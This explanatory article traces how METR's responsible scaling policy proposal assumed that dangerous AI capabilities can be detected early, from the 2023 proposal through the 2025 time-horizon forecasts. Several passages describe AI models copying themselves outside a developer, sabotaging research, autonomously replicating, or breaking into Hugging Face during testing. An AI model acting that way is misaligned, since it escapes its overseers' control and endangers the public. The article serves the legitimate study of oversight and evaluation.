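# How METR framed the predictability assumption behind responsible scaling policies

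## The 2023 proposal and what it assumed about warning

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer sets out which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying models or building more capable ones until those protections improve. The idea took shape in 2023, largely at ARC Evals, a small group that tested language models for dangerous abilities. Every such policy depends on warning, because the developer has to recognize the danger early enough for stopping to help.

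ARC Evals is the former name of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR explained on an early version of its website that it began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), run by Beth Barnes and advised by Paul Christiano, ARC's chief executive. According to METR's list of updates, the group announced its departure from ARC on 19 September 2023, published its RSP proposal a week later, and became METR on 4 December. In a talk early that year, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) had already said that somebody should look at each model, think through how it might cause a catastrophe, and "figure out what the early warnings would be".

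### Five components and one example

The proposal is a web post by METR, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023 and edited a month later. METR says a good RSP covers limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. As an illustration, which it calls a best guess, METR describes a language model that makes bioweapons easier to build. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today. A future model might supply that expertise to everybody else, for instance by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail.

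Limits are the specific observations that would lead a developer to conclude that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe. For bioweapons, the observation would be a test result showing that the model can give this kind of detailed help. METR refers only to "strong capabilities in this area", without naming the test or the score.

Protections are what the developer must have in place to contain the risk, and METR names two for this case. Before anyone deploys the model, restrictions must prevent users, including the developer's own staff, from getting its help with bioweapons, and must do so with very high reliability. Before anyone builds the model, information security must be good enough that no malicious actor can get around those restrictions by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

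Evaluations here test whether a model has abilities that could cause severe harm, and METR asks for procedures that catch early warning signs promptly. The AI company Anthropic released its own RSP a week before METR's post, drawing on ARC Evals' advice. Anthropic (2023) describes one possible early sign, a model that supplies bioweapon-related information no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Such a test is of little use without good elicitation, which means prompting, fine-tuning and equipping a model so that the test shows its full ability, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it.

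If the model has the capability and the developer cannot prevent misuse, METR says the developer should not deploy it at all, even internally. If security is too weak, the developer should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until security is good enough. A developer that can both prevent misuse and secure the weights may continue, which matters because the same knowledge of biology is useful in medicine. For accountability, outsiders should be able to verify that the bioweapons tests took place and to criticise them, and the developer should not be able to change its limit quickly once a model comes near it.

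Each pairing of a limit with a response is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model shows capability X, the developer does Y. Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, uses the phrase for the whole approach in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). He counted up to 20 companies that had by then signed a commitment to write policies of this type.

### Four claims about warning

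METR does not speak of a "predictability assumption" in the post. The phrase is a label for something an if-then commitment takes for granted, namely that people can see a dangerous capability coming early enough to act. It contains four claims:

1. People can specify dangerous capabilities in advance, as limits that a test can observe.
2. Tests show signs of a dangerous capability before a model reaches the limit.
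3. Developers test often enough and thoroughly enough that no model jumps from showing no signs to exceeding the limit between two tests.
4. The time left after the first signs is long enough to add protections or to pause.

METR commits itself most openly to the idea that developers can specify capabilities in advance. It asks them to do so in the limits component, and evidently thought they could, since it considered it realistic to hope for more than one reasonably strong RSP within a few months. Anthropic's policy gives an idea of how far ahead a developer could specify capabilities at the time. METR's second example of a danger is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the capacity of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Anthropic turned early signs of this ability into a concrete limit, a 50% success rate across a list of tasks. For the next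 level of danger, it wrote that it was too early to define capabilities "with any confidence".

In the post, METR also requires that tests show warning signs before a model reaches the limit. It writes that "Good RSPs require evaluations that reliably detect early warnings of key risks," but two sentences later it doubts whether anyone can build such evaluations.

METR's proposal depends on capabilities growing in steps small enough for scheduled tests to catch, but the post neither states nor supports this assumption. It asks developers to catch warning signs promptly, and it lists how often to run tests among the many details still to work out. METR also counts better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as "scaling", along with new training runs, and these could push a model past a limit months after its developer finished training it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous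 Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an ARC Evals report from earlier that year, gives a possible small example. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and harmless, completed a few more ARA-related tasks than a pre-release version did.

METR's proposal allows for protections not being ready when a capability arrives, in which case the developer pauses. Stopping a training run is quicker than building security that keeps out determined thieves, so a developer that is really willing to pause can manage with a short warning. This leaves open how long the pause must last and what competitors do in the meantime. METR suggests that an RSP may let a developer keep scaling despite the warning in some scenarios where other companies' scaling creates unacceptable risk and every other remedy has failed, provided the developer openly admits that its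 own scaling is no longer safe.

### Detecting and forecasting

METR asks developers to test existing models for early signs of dangerous capabilities. It does not forecast when future models will have these capabilities, and it does not require developers to do so. Painter later presented this as an attraction of the approach because it lets people "sidestep that debate" over how fast AI will progress. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are far off, or that the idea is nonsense, loses nothing by promising to act if they appear.

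ARC Evals' technical work made the same distinction between detecting a capability in existing models and forecasting it in larger ones. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to programs that let them run commands and, in most cases, browse the web. They gave the agents 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password on a computer to carrying out a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, often getting stuck in loops or inventing results, and Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from capable of ARA. They write that they "make no effort to forecast" the abilities of larger models, and they knew of no evidence that performance on tests like theirs improves continuously with scale.

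ARC Evals also would not vouch for the next generation of models, such as one trained with 100 times the effective compute, without further tests during training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train a model without improvements in algorithms. So in mid-2023, by its own account, ARC Evals could say that existing agents were well short of the danger, but not how many more steps of scaling would get them there.

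In practice, a developer cannot fully separate detection from forecasting. METR wants strong security in place before anyone builds the bioweapons model, so a positive test on the finished model would come too late. The warning has to come from a weaker predecessor or an earlier stage of the same training run, and treating it as a warning means judging that the next step up might cross the limit. That judgment is a short-range forecast, even though it doesn't include a date. Developers also have to plan protections. Painter describes the policies as working like a roadmap of what a company needs "by the time different dangerous capabilities arrive", and it is hard to see how a company could pace that work without some idea of when they will. Anthropic did promise to forecast its models' capabilities internally before each training run, though it added that these forecasts were "not hard commitments".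 METR did not offer its own basis for forecasting, a trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, until 2025.

### METR's caveats and the October edit

In its main argument for RSPs, METR writes that developers should expect to halt where dangerous capabilities appear and to continue where they do not, but adds in brackets, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" The argument depends heavily on this condition, and METR was not sure it would be met. The science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and nobody could guarantee metrics that reliably catch early signs "while not constantly sounding false alarms".

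These two kinds of error trade off, so a developer who sets the bar low to miss fewer dangers will stop unnecessarily more often. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) was more confident than METR's post and came closest to asserting the assumption outright, writing that "we will probably have stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before something catastrophic happens". Christiano thought that a very good RSP, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, and explained in the comments that this factor reflects the probability of getting such evidence before a catastrophe. On this view, standards had to return "unsafe" in more than 90% of the unsafe cases, but did not have to reliably separate safe systems from unsafe ones. One reader replied that 90% would be too low, and that a higher figure would mean a longer pause. The tenfold and 90% figures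 are Christiano's judgements, not measurements. Christiano worried more that developers would fail to manage dangers they had seen than that dangers would arrive undetected.

METR conceded that for some capabilities, warning alone would not give developers enough time. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed the world towards that point, adequate protection might require advances in basic science that take a "long (and hard-to-predict) time". An RSP might then commit the developer to pausing indefinitely.

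METR added the statement that voluntary commitments will not suffice to contain the risks from AI in its edit of 26 October 2023. Readers had worried that METR would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, and to prefer waiting for test results before pausing, even if the world could achieve an immediate pause globally and reliably. METR also dropped the September opening's descriptions of RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground". The new text says that wide adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, and that METR does not intend them to replace regulation, "now or in the future".

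METR explained only the change about regulation and pauses, but it also softened its wording about warning. In September, it wrote that adopting an RSP should be a strong signal that a developer "will in fact identify" the point at which scaling becomes too dangerous. In October, it wrote that adopting one should "ideally" be a strong signal about the developer's "likelihood of identifying" that point. It also added the condition about accurate evaluations to the October summary of the argument.

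### Objections at the time

Between the two versions, on 14 October, *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023) defended the approach. It was written by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy. In the discussion that followed, Joe Collman objected that a good RSP needs explicit conditions beyond tests. Without a far better understanding of AI systems, Collman argued, any set of tests will eventually prove insufficient, and nobody should expect to know how or why before the failure happens. In his view, besides showing that its tests cover every problem anyone has thought of, a developer needs strong evidence that no other problem could cause a catastrophe, and if it cannot estimate that risk, it should pause until it can. Hubinger largely agreed and saw the solution as a different kind of test, which would require developers to prove they understand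 a model well enough to know whether their other tests had missed something.

METR's caveats only partly answer this objection. METR concedes that tests may fail, and ARC Evals had been blunter in its technical report, where Kinniment and colleagues stressed that their evaluations do not put an upper bound on the risk from a model. The accountability component also helps a little, since outside critics may notice a danger that the developer overlooked. But METR's doubt about false alarms concerns how well a test measures a danger that somebody has already named, while Collman was talking about dangers that nobody has named and for which no test exists. METR also gives developers no rule for when they cannot tell whether their evaluations are accurate enough. Under the proposal, a developer stops when it observes something alarming, but Collman wanted it to stop also when it has no good reason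 to think it would observe a danger if there were one.

Commenting on Christiano's post, Barnes, the head of ARC Evals, asked for specific kinds of criticism. Critics could describe threats that might arise before a model has the capabilities the tests look for, or explain how the tests might fail to capture those capabilities. They could also argue that testing at every fourfold rise in effective compute, the interval in Anthropic's policy, is too infrequent and that "we could blow past the intended capability limits". Barnes therefore regarded the absence of sudden jumps in capability as an open question, even though her group had advised on the policy.

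Barnes nevertheless basically agreed with Christiano that Anthropic's limit would, with more than 90% probability, trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, though she thought much depended on how the company elicited its models' abilities. Testers should count a task as passed if the model succeeds in only 10% of attempts, spend about $1,000 on computation for each task, and tune the model and its tools on similar tasks beforehand. These steps make the limit more likely to trigger early. Barnes also saw perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that the right tools and fine-tuning could already overcome the key limitations of existing agents. She considered that high enough to say that, if she ran the whole world, she would not be scaling up the systems of the day. Anthropic had written that at higher levels of risk it might need to test more often, at every doubling of effective compute.

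## 2024: scores, safety margins and test schedules

In 2023, METR asked developers for tests that catch early signs of danger, but it gave them no way to measure how early a sign was. METR tried to supply one in March 2024, with an example protocol for testing whether AI agents could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish with little human help. The protocol also covered agents that hadn't gone rogue, such as one put to work by a thief who had stolen its weights. METR designed it for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. It left out dangers that don't depend on autonomy, such as advice that lets many more people create a pandemic. Developers would need separate tests for that danger, which is close to the bioweapons example METR had used to explain RSPs six months earlier.

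### From test results to a number of hours

A test with a single pass mark shows only whether a model has passed. METR wanted a score that rises continuously and in roughly even steps, so that developers could state a safety margin, the gap between a model's measured capability and the level they judge dangerous. They could also work out how the score grows with training compute and forecast it for models not yet built. Knowing the size of the gap and how fast it was closing would let them estimate how much warning time was left.

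The score is based on how long each task takes a human. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels. Level L holds tasks that take between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, so tasks at each level take about four times as long as those at the level below. METR illustrated the scoring with several made-up agents, and the last column gives the first agent's success rates.

| Level | Human time | Example task | Success rate |
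|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick research or coding questions | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problems | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Fixing a Linux server | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Making a convincing phishing site | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicating machine learning papers | 0.1 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Finding duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 |
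| 6 | 64–256 hours | Writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet | 0 |

Testers average repeated runs of each task, average the tasks within each level, and add up the seven level averages to get L. For this agent, L = 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 3.34. METR converts L into a horizon in hours with the formula H = 4^L / 60. Here, 4^3.34 is about 103 minutes, so H is about 1.7 hours.

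For example, an agent that completes every task in levels 0 to 2 and nothing harder has an L of 3 and a horizon, H, of 64 minutes, the upper end of level 2. Most agents fail some short tasks and complete some longer ones, and for them H is the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones. Each additional full level multiplies H by four. If a developer decided that agents become dangerous at a horizon of, say, 8 hours, an agent with a horizon of 1.7 hours would have a safety margin of about 1.1 levels. The developer would then want to know how much of that margin the next training run will use up.

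METR used human time because it is relatively objective to measure. It also expected models to do worse on longer tasks if their main weakness is making errors along the way. Each level has a fixed weight, so METR could add tasks later without moving every threshold.

METR scores each task by the model's average success rate. Barnes had argued the previous autumn for counting a task as passed if the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and METR conceded that a rise from 0% to 10% ought to count for more than one from 70% to 80%. But most of the tasks are routine steps, and an agent that completes each step one time in ten will almost never get through dozens in a row. Averages are also less noisy, which makes it harder to rerun a test until it gives the desired result. However, they give little weight to a first, unreliable success, the kind of early sign Barnes had wanted to catch.

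### Adjusting the score

Under the protocol, developers adjust the raw score for what might happen after the test before comparing it with a threshold. A developer planning a larger model has to be sure that it will be safe to possess that model's weights, and one planning to publish weights has to allow for fine-tuning by outsiders. The threshold depends on how much risk the developer will accept and how likely it thinks an agent with a given score is to cause a catastrophe.

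METR had some evidence about the adjustment for elicitation. In a companion study, METR (2024) ran agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. A simple agent succeeded on 5% of them with the raw, pretrained GPT-4 and on 30% with the June 2023 release. METR put the gain from OpenAI's additional training at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the agent with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

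A developer that tests a raw model could therefore miss a gain as large as a whole model generation. The study gives some evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a model has had competent fine-tuning. METR called its results inconclusive and expected "substantial headroom to remain". It could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface, had not tried some obvious techniques, and had not chosen the tasks to represent dangerous abilities.

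These gains are in percentage points on a different set of tasks, so developers can't convert them into hours of horizon. METR also gave no estimate of how the horizon grows with effective compute, though it thought similar experiments could produce one. So in 2024 a developer could measure H but had to guess how large an adjustment to make.

METR thought that if a model's horizon was below 1 hour, keeping, using or deploying it, or scaling it up by another factor of four in effective compute, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. METR also used 0.1% in an example of a risk tolerance, in which each developer accepts less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, and so perhaps less than 0.1% from the next few scale-ups. It did not recommend this tolerance and noted that most industries tolerate far less risk.

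METR set the 1-hour bound by judgement and described it as very conservative. The bound lies almost exactly at the end of level 2, so an agent with a shorter horizon would usually fail at tasks like making the phishing site. It can only be used to judge an agent safe, and METR gave no estimate of the risk from the agent whose 1.7-hour horizon was above it.

### What the score leaves open

METR said it had no mapping from scores to protections "that we feel able to defend". It also had not tested experimentally whether the score rises smoothly with effective compute, or whether it matches expert judgements of how dangerous different models are. Without evidence that the score rises smoothly, a developer has little reason to trust a forecast of it. Tasks were especially scarce at the top of the scale, with only one or two in the last two levels, so one success there can add half a level or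 more, which at least doubles the horizon.

A single score can also hide an odd pattern of abilities. Another of METR's hypothetical agents completes only 70% of the tasks that take 4 to 15 minutes but 20% of the month-long ones. Its horizon is 2.8 hours, longer than the first agent's 1.7, and METR tells testers to treat such a score as misleading.

Elicitation remained a problem even for a careful team. METR thought that if a developer's own team can't get much more out of a model in a month, that is moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, or general progress with agents may make the improvement easy later. In that case the safety margin shrinks without anyone training a new model, and the developer won't notice until it retests the old one.

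METR's tasks would also miss a model dangerous in a narrow way, such as one extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers. METR prioritized general computer tasks because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be quite general. This is a reasonable bet, but it doesn't answer Collman's objection from the previous year that the danger may be one nobody has built a test for.

The last caveat concerns the response to an alarm. In 2023, METR wanted developers to respond to a warning by adding protections or stopping. In the protocol, METR says the right response will often be to pause and build better tests, because the first alarm may be false and protections are expensive. That makes sense when tests are crude and the bar for an alarm is deliberately low, but it gives developers a second chance to decide what counts as dangerous, so they could explain away a timely warning.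 METR expected that developers might face "intense pressures" to build new tests that give the result they want, and it called for independent experts to examine any replacement.

### What the companies promised

By the summer of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies, and METR compared them that August in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR calls these documents frontier AI safety policies because each company has its own name for them. It revised the comparison in November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. The last two editions cover twelve companies, adding Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

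For each element, METR writes a short commentary and then quotes the companies' own text. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, full elicitation in seven, and the timing and frequency of tests in nine. Eight had conditions for halting development, one more than in March, and METR now quotes a passage from Nvidia about pausing "when necessary". A policy counts if it contains the element, whether or not the company has kept its promise. METR calls the document "descriptive, not prescriptive", and does not test in it whether thresholds, elicitation and schedules together give enough warning.

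#### Thresholds

METR's commentary records the kind of warning the policies depend on. In August 2024, METR wrote that language models were not substantially more helpful for bioweapons than a search engine. In November, it reported that OpenAI had rated its new models o1-preview and o1-mini a "medium" risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. In March 2025, METR quoted OpenAI's finding that models like deep research, its web research agent, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before OpenAI added protections.

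The signs came in the order that OpenAI's graded thresholds had predicted, and before the model reached the limit. But METR's August assessment and OpenAI's report on deep research were only six months apart, and the evidence came from OpenAI's tests of its own models. In his February 2025 talk, Painter used OpenAI's bioweapons tests to illustrate the need for outside review, citing work by a METR colleague, Luca Righetti. Agreeing on a dangerous capability in words had not settled how to detect it, since companies were still asking METR which tests could represent each threshold.

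#### Elicitation

The seven companies that promise full elicitation commit to different degrees of effort. Microsoft says it will fine-tune a model to improve its performance on the ability in question, while Google DeepMind says it seeks to equip its models with appropriate tools. These efforts do not establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that nobody could yet truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do, and OpenAI, in its 2025 text, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

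Painter explained that the case for a model's safety at the time was an "inability argument", meaning that the model could not yet do the dangerous thing, or could not do it reliably. To support this argument, testers give a model harder and harder tasks until it fails. Painter thought tasks hard enough to make a model fail were becoming difficult to create. METR had spent months developing AI research tasks that take human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. He suggested that companies might have to base some future limits on how much their own staff use a model for research, or on incident reports. These measures would be more realistic than a test, but they would reveal the danger only once the model was in use.

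#### Test schedules

The testing interval limits how much a model can improve before anyone checks it again. In the text METR quoted in 2024, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" that would flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests, with a safety buffer large enough to cover the gap between tests. Of the twelve policies in the December 2025 edition, only three still had a numerical interval in the text METR quoted on timing.

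| Developer | August 2024 edition | December 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or 6 months of accumulated improvements |
| OpenAI | Includes every rise of more than twofold in effective compute, and major algorithmic breakthroughs | No number; new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold |
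| Google DeepMind | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No number; first release of a new frontier model, then after material gains |
| Naver | Not covered | Aims for every 3 months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance |
| Microsoft | Not covered | At least every 6 months |

Anthropic still uses its fourfold figure, but its October 2024 policy lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic now does a preliminary assessment first, and a model that meets neither condition normally needs no further testing. It measures improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation in calendar time because it has no metric to estimate their effect more precisely. METR's companion study had left the same gap. Google DeepMind had dropped its two figures by March 2025, though it still promised an alert threshold then and wrote that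 it might test more often if progress exceeded its safety buffer. OpenAI's twofold figure was still in the March edition but was gone by December.

METR's commentary makes the testing schedules sound more uniform than they are. In 2024, it wrote that all three companies required tests at regular intervals as well as after large increases in compute, but the OpenAI passage it quotes promises tests "as often as needed" rather than at a set interval. In December 2025, METR defined the scheduling element as "concrete timelines" and concluded that companies would test at regular intervals. Most of the nine policies it counted instead tie testing to events such as a release or a major update.

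A developer that commits to testing on named occasions, such as the release of each important model, may test more often than a fixed schedule would require. But this makes a safety margin harder to set. With a fourfold limit on compute growth between tests, a developer can at least try to estimate how much a model might improve before the next test. If the next test comes with the next release, that improvement depends on how much the company puts into the release.

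### When the warning has to come

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR described another weakness of tests tied to release. Testing before release suits products like cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue its own goals and sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. METR thought this last danger could arise even during training.

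A company can end the risk from using a model by withdrawing it from the public or stopping internal use, but the trained model could still be stolen. METR therefore recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast the capabilities of future models, and avoid building any that their protections can't handle. It still considered testing before release likely to be necessary, but not sufficient.

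The deadline for a warning depends on the danger. A developer needs the warning before release to prevent misuse by the public, before its staff start using the model to prevent misuse by them, and before the dangerous model exists to prevent theft, as in METR's 2023 bioweapons example. In 2024 METR recommended forecasts, which it had not required in 2023, but its protocol still had no figures for turning one model's score into a prediction for the next.

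The policies in the December 2025 edition only partly meet these earlier deadlines. OpenAI's policy covers significant agents deployed only internally, and allows for a test during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. METR also quotes California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

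In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that the models had acted autonomously. The breach happened before any release, during the stage that is supposed to warn of danger. A developer therefore needs some idea of what a model can do before testing starts, if only to decide how securely to isolate it.

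## 2025: a trend offered as a basis for forecasting

In March 2025, METR published the kind of forecast its 2024 protocol had lacked. It found that the length of tasks leading models could complete had grown roughly exponentially since GPT-2 in 2019. In the introduction to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) connected this trend to safety policies. They wrote that many developers have committed to choosing protections according to measured capabilities, so benchmarks that can "accurately track and forecast AI capabilities" are a foundation for managing risk. A developer could use a dependable trend to estimate roughly how long it has, which matters for protections that take years to build.

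### How METR measured the trend

METR used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection covering cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, and take between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR wrote the short tasks because GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail at everything longer than a minute, so without those tasks the trend couldn't go back before 2023.

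Skilled professionals and METR staff made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, called baselines, which took 2,529 hours in all. For most tasks, METR used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

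Here t is the time the task takes a human, while h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 with base-2 logarithms, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a horizon of 110 minutes would succeed on about 35% of tasks that take 220 minutes.

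The best model in the paper's later edition, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). Horizons at an 80% success rate were 4 to 6 times shorter but doubled about as fast.

The trend relates the horizon to a model's release date rather than to effective compute, so it forecasts the horizon of the best model on the market in a given year. A developer about to train a model with four times as much compute can't use the trend to predict what that model will be able to do.

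### From a horizon to a warning time

Forecasting danger also requires a threshold, and Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. They end the 80% range at mid-2031 in the introduction but at mid-2030 in the discussion. Only the discussion's date fits the width of about two years that they give elsewhere, which makes the range mid-2028 to mid-2030. The central estimate was late 2029 in the first edition, before they added o3.

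The warning time follows from the doubling time and the distance still to cover:

warning time = doubling time × log2(threshold / current horizon)

Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a 91-fold increase, or about 6.5 doublings, which would take 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling. In January 2026, METR published revised measurements, called Time Horizon 1.1, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table applies all three rates to three starting points: o3's measured horizon, the 320-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in the revised measurements, and a hypothetical in which o3's true horizon was ten times METR's estimate.

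| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 207 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 minutes (o3) | 6.5 | 3.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5.0 | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,100 minutes (o3, if underestimated tenfold) | 3.2 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |

The tenfold error is METR's own example. In its web summary of the paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR argued that its forecasts are fairly robust because an error that large would move the arrival date by only around two years. The arithmetic is right, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 1.9 years at 207 days each. But losing 1.9 years is serious for a developer that has 3.7 years to prepare. If the doubling time were shorter, the error would remove fewer months but still about half of the preparation time.

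The argument fails altogether for a nearer threshold, such as 20 hours. In November 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is only 2.9 doublings short of 20 hours. If METR had underestimated that horizon tenfold, the true figure would already exceed 20 hours.

An error in the growth rate matters even more over long periods. Kwa and colleagues calculated the effect for a forecast starting from o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At the past growth rate, models would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, but if horizons took twice as long to double, that would add 4.8 years, so the forecast depends mainly on whether the past rate continues.

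### Forecast and outcome

Over the following nine months, horizons grew faster than the seven-month doubling trend. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote that they had grown about sixfold since publication. That is a doubling about every three and a half months. A seven-month doubling time would have produced a factor of 2.4 over that period, and a four-month one a factor of 4.8.

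The exact factor, and so the apparent size of the miss, depends heavily on the last model in the series. In METR's original measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 had about five times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper's first edition. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released earlier the same autumn, had about three times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on trend because its result fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month doubling times.

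Time Horizon 1.1 gives a steadier comparison because it uses many models, but METR changed the tasks at the same time, adding 73 and removing 15 for a total of 228. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so the new tasks account for the rest of the drop to 131 days. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. For a developer starting from o3's horizon, this revision alone would shorten the warning time by about seven months.

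METR had allowed for faster growth, though not in its central estimate. In the March 2025 summary, METR was fairly confident only that the rate lay between one and four doublings a year. The sixfold rise works out at about 3.4 doublings a year, and a doubling time of 131 days at 2.8, so both fall within that range. But the range is very wide for planning, since 6.5 doublings could take anywhere from 1.6 to 6.5 years. METR also reported that fitting only the models from 2024 and 2025 would bring the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years. In its August *Progress Report* (2025), METR said that recent capabilities might have advanced even faster than the long-term trend.

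Kwa and colleagues plausibly suggested that the trend had sped up because developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought this was more likely than not to raise the growth rate, though it could also be a one-time gain. They kept the long-run rate for the main forecast because they had few recent models and could hardly distinguish the acceleration from noise. That is sound statistical practice, but for a safety policy a forecast that is too slow is more dangerous than one that is too fast, so a cautious developer would have planned for the recent rate.

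Kwa still stood by the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by the linear extrapolation that it would reach one month in 2030. Under Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models before 2023. A line fitted over more than six years changes little when progress is fast in the latest year, so although it summarizes the past well, it is a poor guide to how much warning is left.

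The assumption of a constant rate may also fail just when warning matters most. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time needed to reach one-month horizons. They also noted that an AI able to do every task a human expert can would have an infinite horizon, so building one would require growth to eventually exceed any exponential. There is little data on when such growth would start. According to Kwa's note, changing one setting for this effect in a forecasting model by the AI Futures group can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

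### Limits METR stated

METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR trusts the slope of the trend more than any single horizon because a batch of unusually hard tasks lowers all models' scores together.

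The slope is still sensitive to the tasks METR uses, as the revision showed. *How to game the METR plot*, an outside critique, objected that frontier progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. Kwa agreed that the number of tasks was becoming a problem. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, to 31, but had human timings for only five of them. If METR systematically misjudges the length of the others, it may also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

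Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, competition mathematics and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer visually, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The doubling time was about three months for one set of mathematics problems but about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR saw no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, although it warned that the data were noisy and that people may build benchmarks where they expect rapid progress.

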